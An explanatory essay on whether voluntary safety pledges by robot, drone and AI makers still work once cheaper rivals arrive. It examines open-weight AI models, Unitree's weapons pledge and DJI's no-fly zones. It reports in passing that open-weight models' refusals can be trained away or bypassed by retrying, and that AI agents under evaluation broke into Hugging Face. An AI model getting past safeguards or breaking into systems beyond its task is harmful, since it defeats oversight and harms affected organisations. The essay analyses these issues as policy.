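# Do safety pledges by leading robot, drone and AI makers still matter once cheap copies arrive?

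## What safety pledges promise and why copies might undo them

A safety pledge is a company's public, voluntary promise to limit how it builds, sells or uses a product. Makers of robots, drones and artificial intelligence (AI) models have made such pledges because their products are useful to both honest and dishonest buyers. A walking robot can inspect a factory or carry a gun, and an AI model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. A pledge binds only the company that makes it. Competitors can still sell similar products without one, often for less money, so the pledge's value depends partly on what they do.

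Two AI models from 2026 show how a rival's product might undo one company's precautions. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build a complete software attack without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders of computer systems. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with strong abilities of the same kind. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. They published these results through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so outside measurements are useful. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least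 once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for any openly available model but still behind the leading models, so GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are only roughly similar in ability.

Claude Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Z.ai was a follower, a producer that reaches a given ability after the leader, usually at lower cost, by copying or by its own work. Lead time is the number of months between the leader's release of an ability and a follower's. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds). Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and customers can use the models only through interfaces that a provider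 controls.

A safeguard is a concrete measure that prevents or limits harm, whether or not a company promised it. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for attack code and a software lock that keeps a drone away from airports. A company can also promise good conduct without building any safeguards to ensure it.

Switching happens when users blocked by one product's safeguards move to another product without them. In the best-documented case, the users were defending against an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first sent the attack logs to frontier models behind commercial services. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards rejected them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating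 a break-in from someone committing one. The staff instead ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

### Three kinds of pledge

Some pledges limit how a product is used or who can buy it. In 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised in an open letter that they "will not weaponize" their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* printed the letter in full. A limit on use requires someone to monitor users, and the signatories offered to review customers' plans "when possible". Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and has had to look for the fraudulent accounts that Chinese laboratories used to reach it anyway.

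Other pledges concern limits that makers build into the product to resist misuse, even by buyers who have never read the terms of sale. The robot makers promised less here, saying only that they would "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk. AI companies have gone further, since refusals and filters are now standard in commercial models.

A company may also promise to delay, restrict or withhold a release. Anthropic limited its release of Claude Mythos Preview, and companies behind the leaders have begun to do something similar. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified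 such a delay on safety grounds.

Copies affect these promises differently. A ban on weapons covers only the signatory's robots, not a rival's. Whether a built-in limit carries over to a copy depends on how the copy was made. A promise to delay release is the most vulnerable, because its value depends on how long the public goes without the ability. If a leader holds back an ability for a year but a follower releases it to everyone after four months, the leader keeps the ability from the public for those four months and withholds only its own version for the other eight.

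### Four kinds of competitor

Talk of "copycats" tends to run together competitors who got their abilities in quite different ways.

An equal rival at the frontier develops an ability through its own research at about the same time as the pledging company. OpenAI was such a rival to Anthropic in April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made two of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen since it began testing. Because neither rival has much of a lead, each can undermine the other's pledge from the first day, although each also has a reputation and paying customers to protect.

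A cheap independent follower arrives later and does its own work, helped by published research and by the knowledge that the thing is possible. The price difference can be large. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, and its figures use the developers' advertised prices.)

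A direct copy is a robot that someone else builds to the original design, or an AI model's original weights on someone else's computers. Open-weight models are easy to copy directly, and their makers usually intend this. Directly copying a model with private weights would require a leak or a theft.

A distilled model is trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The copier sees only the original's answers, not its weights. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission.

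Only direct copies and distilled models are imitations in the strict sense. A distiller needs access to the leader's model, so withholding that model deprives the distiller of material, but it does much less to slow an independent follower. Outsiders often cannot tell a distilled model from an independent one, and a single model can be partly distilled and partly independent work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Z.ai did not comment on the suspicion. Z.ai also did its own work on the successor, GLM-5.3, deliberately adding training data and environments that rewarded the model for certain behaviour, according to the article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

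### Where an AI model's safeguards sit

Whether a safeguard survives copying depends on where it is. A model-level safeguard is trained into the model's weights. The usual example is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. A system-level safeguard is one the provider runs around the model. For example, a filter may check each request before it reaches the model and block those that look like attempts to build a weapon.

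Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The screening works when people use the model through Z.ai's own service, because each request goes to Z.ai's computers. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home bypasses it, and Z.ai can't ban that person because they have no account. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that the maker of a private model can repair it when someone finds a way round its protections, but nobody can recall weights that are already out.

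Refusal training does come with a downloaded model, but the user also gets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can train it further until it stops refusing. AISI judges that this is often easy. Its own testers did not need to retrain DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally declined a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). They got past these refusals by trying again a few times.

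### The argument in five premises

The claim that copies make safety pledges pointless joins several separate claims, and it is easier to test when they stand apart:

1. Products of similar ability arrive soon after the leader's.
2. Those products lack the leader's safeguards.
3. The people whom the safeguards would have stopped switch to those products.
4. The pledge therefore prevents little harm.
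5. The pledge still costs the company that made it, and the company will therefore weaken it.

Companies that make pledges have made parts of this argument themselves. The robot makers wrote that "our commitment alone is not enough" and asked for laws. Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", which is premise 2 applied to one kind of competitor. Anthropic used this danger to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so it had a policy to defend when it made the claim.

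Whether Premise 1 holds depends on what counts as "similar" and "soon". *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures lead time as the number of days from when a publicly available private model first matched a model's overall score to when that model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December. The premise would be false if the lead were several years or kept growing, or if followers matched the leader on average scores but not on the abilities that make the product dangerous. An overall score can hide a gap on one task. When American and British government institutes tested an earlier Kimi model, K3, on 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws, it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable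 private models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. The gap can also be narrower on a dangerous ability than overall. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), rated GLM-5.2 level with a six-month-old American model in general ability and with a four-month-old one in cyber ability.

A test would refute premise 2 if it gave the leader's and the follower's products the same harmful tasks and the follower's safeguards stopped about as many. For an open-weight model, the test must include a user who runs it privately and tries to remove its protections. Both sides' products are imperfect, since testers have also found ways around the safeguards of private models. "Lack" is also a matter of degree. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American reference models, but seemed harder to trick with cleverly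 worded prompts than other Chinese open-weight models.

Testing premise 3 requires evidence about whether would-be attackers switch. Hugging Face's staff switched promptly, but they were skilled, faced an emergency and were doing nothing wrong. Investigations of real crimes could refute the premise by showing that most people blocked by a safeguard either gave up or stayed with a familiar product and tried to trick it. Some may lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves, and a company that runs one for them can add its own filters.

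Premise 4 is an inference, and one can accept the first three premises in a mild form and still reject it. Suppose that a safeguard prevents a constant amount of harm *H* each month while no substitute exists, that a substitute arrives after *L* months, and that a share *s* of the blocked users then switch and do the same harm with it. Over *T* months the safeguard prevents

*H* × [*L* + (1 − *s*)(*T* − *L*)].

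Over two years, with a lead time of four months, the safeguard prevents a quarter of the harm it would have prevented without any substitute if 90% switch, and 58% if half switch. These numbers are invented, but they show that "little harm" requires both a short lead time and nearly complete switching. The formula also leaves out what defenders achieve during the lead time. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders given Claude Mythos Preview by Anthropic found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and any that are repaired stay repaired after the follower arrives. Evidence of large, lasting gains like these would count against premise 4. Evidence supporting the premise would show that the leader's safeguards no longer reduce marginal risk once a substitute is on sale. Marginal risk is the risk that a product adds to what people could already do with the products and knowledge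 available.

The last premise combines a claim about cost with a prediction about behaviour. A pledge could cost a company the legitimate customers whom a filter turns away, and others could leave for rivals that advertise having no filters. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, thought that Z.ai had hurried out GLM-5.2 to profit from researchers' resentment of safeguards that Anthropic had silently applied to them. But a pledge may also bring in money, and the robot makers plainly hoped so when they wrote that weapons would damage public trust in their machines. Sales records showing that pledges pay for themselves would refute the claim about cost. The prediction would fail if companies kept or tightened their pledges after followers had caught up, and Anthropic's successive revisions of its safety policy are an obvious place to check. A company can also weaken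 a pledge for reasons unrelated to followers, such as pressure from an equal rival or a government, so a weaker pledge would confirm the premise only if the timing and the company's stated reasons pointed to the cheaper product.

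## The robot makers' pledge against weapons

Six companies signed the robot makers' letter of October 2022, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree Robotics, of Hangzhou in China. The letter is an odd test of the argument because Unitree did more than any other company to make legged robots cheap. Less than two years after the letter, Chinese state television broadcast footage of Unitree robots in a military exercise, one of them firing a rifle mounted on its back.

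### What the six companies promised

The other four signatories were Agility Robotics, an American maker of two-legged robots; ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots; Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company that sells robots to researchers; and Open Robotics, which maintains free software that many robot builders use. In the text that Axios printed, the central promise not to weaponize robots is firm and also covers the software the companies develop for advanced robotics.

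Their promises about customers are looser. They offered to review buyers' plans, but not to track resold robots or disable any that had been armed. They set no date for the technical features they planned to explore.

The companies also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that nations use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. This could mean that they didn't object to the armed machines that armies and police forces already had, or more broadly that they accepted whatever a government does with a robot. The narrow reading fits the letter better, since the promise not to weaponize has no exception for governments, but a company with a military customer could cite the broad one.

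The signatories were worried mainly about private individuals arming robots. Videos that spread that year showed people strapping powerful guns to legged robots, and some included instructions. Crowe (2022) noted in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* that several of the machines came from companies that signed the letter. The signatories asked lawmakers to help promote safe use and to prohibit misuse, and asked everyone else in robotics, from researchers to users, to make similar pledges.

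The letter does not define "weaponize" and provides for no audits or penalties. A signatory that breaks its word risks only its reputation. In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, Open Robotics, one of the six signatories, conceded that its permissive software licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep its work out of weapons. It could promise only to withhold its own labour and expertise. A company that has released an open-weight AI model is in roughly the same position.

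### How legged robots became cheap

The cheap robot dog grew out of research that the US military paid for and universities published. Martina, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, traced it to an Army programme that ran from 2010 to 2020 and to related work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2016 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania removed the heavy central gearbox and put motors in the robot's legs, which helped it sense the ground and respond. MIT's Mini Cheetah, presented in 2019, was stronger and could do a backflip. A few months earlier Ben Katz, one of its developers, had published a master's thesis describing its actuators, the motor units that move the joints. Within six months he found Chinese companies making copies, which were for sale on the shopping site AliExpress.

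Wang Xingxing, who founded Unitree in 2016, cited both the MIT work and the Pennsylvania paper in his master's thesis that year. Katz told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were almost identical to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter". Joao Ramos, who worked in the same laboratory, agreed that Unitree had copied the shape and structure, but credited the company with the engineering that turned a research machine into a mass product. Unitree says it developed its motors and controllers independently. Martina found nothing underhanded in this, since the researchers had published their results openly to stimulate progress in the field.

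So Unitree is a follower that combined copying with its own work, and the design it copied did not belong to a company that had made a pledge. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, uses different technology, so stricter control over who could buy one would have done little to slow Unitree.

Unitree's Go2 robot dog, launched in 2023, starts at $1,600. The research firm Kharon put the price of Boston Dynamics' Spot at $75,000 in 2025, and The Wire China, a business magazine, put a Boston Dynamics robot dog at more than $100,000. Los Angeles police acquired a $277,918 Boston Dynamics robot in 2023, while police in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for their first Unitree and $4,625.50 each for two more. A Topeka police spokesman told The Wire China that Boston Dynamics had a much better product but his department couldn't afford it.

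These comparisons exaggerate the price gap for buyers who need a robot to carry heavy loads, because the Go2 is small. Unitree's larger B series, which includes the model that carried a rifle in 2024, lists for under $100,000 in the United States. It may still cost less than Spot, but the difference is not fiftyfold.

Unitree claims 60% of worldwide unit sales of four-legged robots. Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli (2025), in *Quadruped State of The Market*, estimated its 2023 share at 70%, with about ten times the shipments of the next competitor. Company filings show that Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots and 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Unitree and Boston Dynamics were much closer in revenue. Knuhtsen and colleagues put Unitree's annual revenue at a little over $140 million and Boston Dynamics' at between $100 million and $200 million, including its warehouse machines. They also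 argued that Unitree makes a healthy profit on each robot because its parts are cheap and it sells in high volume. If they are right, its low prices would probably outlast any cut in Chinese subsidies.

### The armed robots

People were arming Unitree's robots before the company signed the pledge. In August 2022 an exhibitor at an arms fair near Moscow showed a robot dog with a rocket launcher on its back, and the machine under the black cloth cover appeared to be a Unitree. The display came two months before the pledge, so it can't count as a failure of it, but it did give Unitree some warning of what customers might do.

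The first well-documented case after the letter came in the autumn of 2023, when US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 and fired it remotely in an exercise.

In May 2024 China's state broadcaster showed robot dogs in a joint exercise of the Chinese and Cambodian armed forces. Accounts differ on which model took part. Kharon identified it as the B1. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) also identifies it as the B1 and describes the robots as carrying assault rifles. Martina named a modified B1 as the robot that state television showed firing a rifle, and said the smaller Go2 had also appeared alongside Chinese troops. The armed robot in 2024 was probably a B1, and the Go2's appearances with soldiers probably explain the confusion.

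In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video of a Go2, also armed with a rifle, running beside soldiers and firing at a target. The Unitree logo is visible in close-up. That July a vocational college in Chongqing posted footage of a training exercise with two armed Unitree robots, one carrying a rifle and the other launching a rocket across an athletics field. Robot dogs also appeared in the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, though Sun does not say who made them. In October another Chinese company's "Robot Wolf" machines took part in mock beach landings.

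Unitree denies any part in this. It has said it does not sell to the Chinese military, and it told The Wire China that it had no business with "military-affiliated parties". In August 2025 it added that third parties had made all the military modifications. Kharon could not establish how the army got the robots it used in exercises. A Chinese rule from March 2025 restricts what anyone may publish about the military, so Unitree might be unable to explain how the army got them even if it knew.

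Some of the most alarming footage is fake. Steinwehr (2026), in *Fact check*, examined two widely shared videos of humanoid robots at shooting practice, which many posts attributed to Unitree, and found that both were AI-generated. In one, a robot passes through a stack of sandbags, and a rifle magazine disappears two seconds after the robot loads it. The original poster on a Chinese platform had labelled the videos as AI-generated, but others dropped the label when they reposted them. The robot-dog footage is better evidence because it came from the military, the state broadcaster and the college. But it is also publicity, and analysts told Kharon that such robots probably have limited use in battle for now.

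### Imitation, resale or state demand

The best-documented armed robots are genuine products of Unitree, which signed the pledge. This suggests that the pledge was not defeated by companies that copied a signatory's product and never signed, though the Robot Wolf might be such a case. Copying mattered at an earlier stage, because without a published design and a supply of copied actuators, there might be no $1,600 robot dog for a hobbyist or a college to arm. Price matters less to an army, and the Chinese army could presumably have found a more expensive robot if it had needed one.

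Resale fits more of the evidence. Kharon reported that nearly 30 Chinese universities had bought Unitree products over five years. At least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research or manufacturing, and at least five were on American or Canadian export control lists. A robot that such a university buys for research could easily end up with soldiers. Nobody has publicly traced a robot from a university to the military this way, however, and the Chongqing drill suggests that resale may not be necessary, since students, staff and a military training team developed it together at the college.

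Some of this was within Unitree's control. In December 2022, two months after the letter, procurement documents from North University of China listed the purpose of a Unitree purchase as "weapon science and technology". Unitree had promised in the letter to review its customers' intended applications carefully. It broke that promise if it saw those documents and sold the robot anyway. If it never looked, its review was worth very little. The university's long history of weapons research was reason enough to ask how the robot would be used.

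Sun prefers a third explanation, state demand. In his view the Chinese government never had to give Unitree orders, because the company was responding to ordinary commercial incentives. It accepted an official designation that brought tax breaks and cheaper finance, and disclosed about $10.5 million in tax benefits for the first nine months of 2025. It sold mainly to universities and researchers, who supplied 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in that period. In November 2025 a ministry appointed Wang vice chair of a national standards committee whose members include a research institute of a large defence group. Together, these steps brought Unitree's machines within the military's reach.

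This is plausible, but Sun claims more than his evidence supports. Unitree's 364-page share prospectus does not mention the military, and he treats this omission as evidence of how the system works, but a company with no military business would also have left the subject out. Tax breaks and committee seats show that the state favoured Unitree, as it probably would have favoured any successful robot maker. They do not show how a particular B1 robot came to carry a rifle.

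State demand is still the best of the three explanations, partly because it also covers the American cases. The US Army has agreed to buy four Unitree robot dogs since 2023 for a little over $60,000, according to spending records reviewed by The Wire China. One request for a waiver from buy-American rules cited a lack of satisfactory American alternatives, though Martina could not establish whether that purchase went ahead. The Army bought the robots for research, and nobody has shown that it armed them. But the Marines did put a rocket launcher on a robot dog, which a Chinese incentive system cannot explain.

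Ghost Robotics, an American company that never signed the letter, is the clearest evidence that armies can get legged robots whatever the signatories do. Gavin Kenneally, one of the Pennsylvania researchers behind the 2016 design, co-founded the company to sell the technology. Its first customer was the command that oversees the Navy SEALs. It has delivered roughly 1,000 Vision 60 robots at $165,000 or more each, most of them to armed forces and government agencies, mainly for surveillance and search work. A South Korean defence company bought 60% of the business in 2024.

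The Vision 60 is an advanced rival to Spot rather than a cheap copy, and it costs more than most estimates of Spot's price. It serves a market that the signatories partly gave up. The argument that copies make pledges pointless depends on blocked users switching to a cheaper product. Military buyers can switch to a more expensive one, and they could have done so even if Unitree had never existed.

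Unitree signed the same pledge as Boston Dynamics, which also complicates the premise that followers lack the leader's safeguards. Neither company had promised a concrete safeguard, such as a mechanism to stop a robot from working with a gun attached, so there was nothing in the product for a buyer to remove or a copier to leave out.

### What the pledge achieved

No one has shown, in any of the cases above, that a signatory fitted the weapon itself or took a contract to do so. That is some evidence that the companies kept the narrowest part of their promise, although in China it rests mainly on Unitree's word. Keeping it has probably cost them little. At $165,000 each, Ghost's 1,000 robots come to about $165 million over the company's whole life, roughly one year's revenue for Boston Dynamics. The signatories have lost less than that, because most of those robots do surveillance and search,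 and a signatory could sell unarmed robots for the same work without breaking the pledge.

Signing the pledge did not spare Unitree from government restrictions either. The Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies in 2026 (Sun dates the listing to February, Martina to June). The designation limits the US military's future use of Unitree's technology but is not a sanction. In July American regulators banned imports of future models of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, including Unitree's.

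The letter's most useful part may be its request for laws, because Boston Dynamics followed it up. In Massachusetts, where the company is based, two legislators filed a bill against armed robots in 2023. Boston Dynamics publicly supported it, alongside the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and two industry associations, and the company's lawyer testified for a later version in July 2025. Boston Dynamics might have lobbied for a law even without the letter, to protect its reputation from people who put guns on robots.

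The current text, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would make it a crime to knowingly manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot or drone with a weapon mounted on it. A first offence would carry between 18 months and five years in prison, and people could also sue over violations. The law would apply equally to the owner of a Unitree and the owner of a Spot, whether or not the manufacturer had signed the letter, so it would deal with the hobbyists who prompted the letter far better than the letter could.

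The bill exempts the US Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard and companies working within a defence contract, so Ghost Robotics could go on supplying the military. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They would need a warrant wherever an officer would need one to enter, and would have to report all uses quarterly. The attorney general could also grant waivers, including for work on technology that detects or prevents the arming of robots, the kind of feature the signatories had said they would explore.

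California's legislature approved a bill on armed robots without a dissenting vote, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because it would have limited police use too much, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). Legislators in New York have proposed similar bills. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, published on 30 November by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) warned that Americans have no laws protecting them from police who use armed robots and drones.

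Massachusetts has come closest to passing one. Its House approved the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, but the bill was still in a Senate committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). The Senate also added a similar ban to a large economic development bill, according to the Massachusetts Senate's 23 July announcement, *Economic Development Bill* (2026). *2025-2026 Legislative Session Wrap-Up* (Mahoney, 2026) explains that the two chambers passed different versions of that larger bill, so a committee of negotiators has until the end of the year to agree on a text. The negotiators could drop the robot provisions, and both chambers would still have to approve any compromise.

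## Safety limits in the drone market

DJI, the Shenzhen company that dominates the consumer drone market, for about ten years sold drones that would not fly near major airports unless DJI unlocked them, though no law required this. It ended the block in the United States in January 2025, after doing the same in much of Europe. Both DJI and Unitree are Chinese companies that lead their markets with low-priced products, but only DJI had built a working safeguard into them.

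Geofencing is software that compares a drone's satellite position with a map of restricted areas. According to Fortune (2015), DJI's app warned pilots near such an area and the drone would not enter it. Broadcast identification transmits the drone's identity and position by radio so the authorities can trace the pilot. A maker can also refuse to sell to certain countries or customers, or forbid combat use in its contracts with dealers, but of these measures only geofencing stops a flight that is about to happen.

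### Why DJI gave up its no-fly zones

DJI began blocking flights around airports in 2013, when small drones were new and few rules covered them. It added zones in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crashed on the White House lawn, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. The wider system included prisons, power plants, and temporary closures for forest fires and stadium events. Pilots with a good reason to enter the strictest zones had to apply to DJI for an unlocking licence and wait for someone to review the request.

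The withdrawal started in January 2024 in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. In the US, DJI began replacing its own maps with those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, on 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025). It also turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot but does not stop the drone from flying. DJI said this was in line with "the operator bearing final responsibility".

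Many people objected, and within days DJI published a defence. DJI argued that regulators had had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory and had instead chosen broadcast identification, automated flight approvals and training. A pilot could get instant FAA clearance to fly near an airport and still have to wait for DJI's approval, a delay that was worst for rescue teams. DJI's map also differed from the FAA's in places, so pilots were unsure where they could fly.

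These are good reasons. DJI's further claim that geofencing had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool" is much weaker, because geofencing did more than teach owners about airspace. It could keep a drone on the ground until DJI issued a licence.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* pointed out that the US House of Representatives had passed a bill in September 2024 that would have effectively banned new DJI drones. DJI called the suggestion false. The dates mostly support the denial, because the European change began eight months before the House vote. But a company that expects a ban has less reason to keep inconveniencing its customers for the regulator's benefit, and we can't tell from DJI's denial whether that influenced its decision.

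Nobody has shown that a cheaper rival forced DJI's decision to remove geofencing. According to the argument that copies make pledges pointless, a leader weakens its safeguards because followers undercut it. But DJI was itself the cheap producer, and it said it acted because customers were impatient and regulators had never asked for geofencing. The safeguard had been unusually effective because DJI's map governed most consumer drones, but this also meant that one update could remove the limit from most of them as fast as owners installed it. Experts quoted in a 2025 Associated Press report, carried by The Independent, wanted the FAA to consider requiring all manufacturers to fit geofencing, a rule that would have taken the choice away from DJI.

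### Airport sightings before and after the change

The best available numbers are the FAA's counts of reported drone sightings near American airports. The FAA received 327 reports in the first quarter of 2024 and 411 in the first quarter of 2025, when DJI dropped its zones, a rise of 26% (Drone Industry Review, 2025). Later figures collected by Magill (2026) in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* make that decision look less harmful. The FAA received 320 reports in the first quarter of 2026, slightly fewer than in the same quarter of 2024, when the zones were still in force. Second-quarter reports, which are always higher because of the weather, fell from 617 in 2025 to 601 in 2026.

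If the zones had been keeping many careless pilots away from airports, the higher level should have lasted, or risen as more owners installed the update. The number of drones was probably growing too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites an FAA forecast that the commercial fleet alone would pass one million by the end of 2025. So the counts are mild evidence against the zones having had a large effect. The jump in early 2025 may be partly due to the scare over mysterious lights in New Jersey a few weeks earlier, which had people watching the sky for drones.

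Pilot sightings are only limited evidence because a reported drone may not be one, and a pilot passing at speed can rarely tell who made it. Magill describes a United Airlines crew who reported a possible drone on approach to Newark in June 2026; the FAA later found no evidence of one. Three days later, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone near Kennedy Airport, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. There is less evidence for Europe, where DJI said it had seen "no evidence of increased risk" but gave no figures.

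Geofencing never kept drones out of every place where they were illegal. General Aviation News reported in 2020, while DJI's zones were in force, that researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University had found that only 19 of 271 detected flights had FAA approval for that place and time. About a third were above the legal altitude. Fox News reported that drones accounted for 122 of 240 near misses at the 30 busiest US airports over the past decade, most of which fell within the geofencing years.

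On 9 January 2025, according to Airspace Watch (2026), a small civilian drone struck a water bomber fighting a wildfire near Los Angeles and put it out of service. The collision has become part of the debate, but it isn't evidence against DJI's removal of its American zones, which came four days later. The U.S. Forest Service (2026) counted 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, 184 of them at that month's Eaton and Palisades fires. Those fires burned both before and after the change on 13 January, so the total can't be attributed to either the old policy or the new one. Fire managers must stop all their aircraft whenever a drone is sighted.

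The FAA also funded a study that detected drones by their radio signals. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), by the university group ASSURE, recorded more than 5,000 flights between November 2023 and November 2024. The researchers found flights above the 400-foot limit and close to airfields, and warned that the end of DJI's geofencing could bring more drones into protected airspace. Their data stop just before that change took effect in the United States, so repeating the survey with the same sensors would test the warning far better than pilots' sightings can.

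### Sales bans and drones built from parts

DJI has also tried to keep its products out of wars. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended business in both countries while it reviewed its legal obligations. It said its dealers had agreed not to sell to customers who clearly planned military use, or to help adapt drones for it. DJI has kept to that position in public. *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026) quotes a company statement that it had "consistently condemned the use of our products in combat" and taken steps to prevent it.

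DJI's official suspension of sales in Ukraine did little to keep its drones away from the front. Both armies kept using its small camera drones to find targets, direct artillery and drop grenades, and volunteers and traders bought them in other countries. In 2023 Ukraine's prime minister said that his country was buying 60% of the world's output of DJI's Mavic line, though he may well have exaggerated.

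A manufacturer's refusal to sell affects only the first sale, and anyone can buy a drone in a third country and take it to the front. Geofencing the battlefield would have grounded the defenders' drones along with the attackers'. Some users also altered the software to remove DJI's limits.

Armies soon had an alternative that needed nothing from DJI. The small attack drones that both sides now use in huge numbers were developed from hobby racing drones, which a pilot steers through goggles showing the view from an onboard camera. Builders assemble them from standard motors, frames, batteries and circuit boards made by many factories. The drones can run free flight software such as Betaflight or ArduPilot, which anyone may download and change, and the only no-fly limits are those the builder chooses. In 2024 and 2025 such a drone typically cost $400 to $500. Ukraine's defence ministry said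 it had bought more than 1.5 million in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025.

These drones come from a separate line of hobby engineering and are not copies of a DJI product, so DJI could not have prevented them by guarding its designs more closely. The parts and software are so common that no single maker's limits could constrain an army, or a smuggler willing to learn to solder.

Safety limits could still restrain people who aren't trying to evade them. DJI said it created geofencing to keep pilots from "unintentionally flying in restricted airspace", and someone who doesn't know that a stadium is off limits will not build a drone to get round the restriction. Nearly all soldiers have switched to unrestricted drones, but probably almost no holidaymakers have. So DJI's ban on sales to the two warring countries lost most of its effect almost at once, while its no-fly zones could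 keep some value for years, even in a market full of unrestricted parts.

### Remote ID, a legal duty

DJI's main argument for dropping its zones was that regulators had chosen Remote ID instead. This American rule requires a drone to broadcast an identifier and its position while it flies. Manufacturers must build the function into drones they produce for the US market, and pilots must fly a drone that has it or attach a separate broadcasting module. DroneLife reported that the FAA put off full enforcement from September 2023 to 16 March 2024 because manufacturers and pilots weren't ready.

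The rule covers roughly every drone that owners must register. Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* lists the exceptions, which include recreational drones under 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams) and flights inside areas that the FAA has set aside for hobbyists. The FAA can also waive the requirement in special cases, such as for home-built drones. This leaves a gap where the danger is greatest, because the people best able to avoid DJI's limits are those who build their own drones, which have no factory-installed transmitter. Builders can add a transmitter module, but someone planning a crime has no reason to do so.

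Compliance among manufacturers was uneven at first. Just before full enforcement began, the drone-detection company SkySafe graded seven brands, and ASDNews (2024) published the results. Only Skydio, an American maker, was fully ready. DJI had minor issues, and three brands did not comply at all. One of the three, EXO, sold rebranded drones from another manufacturer, and one of its models had no compliance markings or serial number. SkySafe sells detection equipment, so it has an interest in the subject, but DJI's good grade suggests that the cheap market leader was not the main offender.

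Later figures for owners are worse. In December 2025 the aviation practice Rupprecht Law searched the FAA's aircraft register for four brands, including DJI and several makers of crop-spraying drones. Of 7,459 aircraft, 4,612 (62%) appeared not to comply, because their registered serial numbers matched neither a drone with built-in Remote ID nor an add-on module. Only 18 owners of drones without a built-in system on record, or 0.4%, had registered a module.

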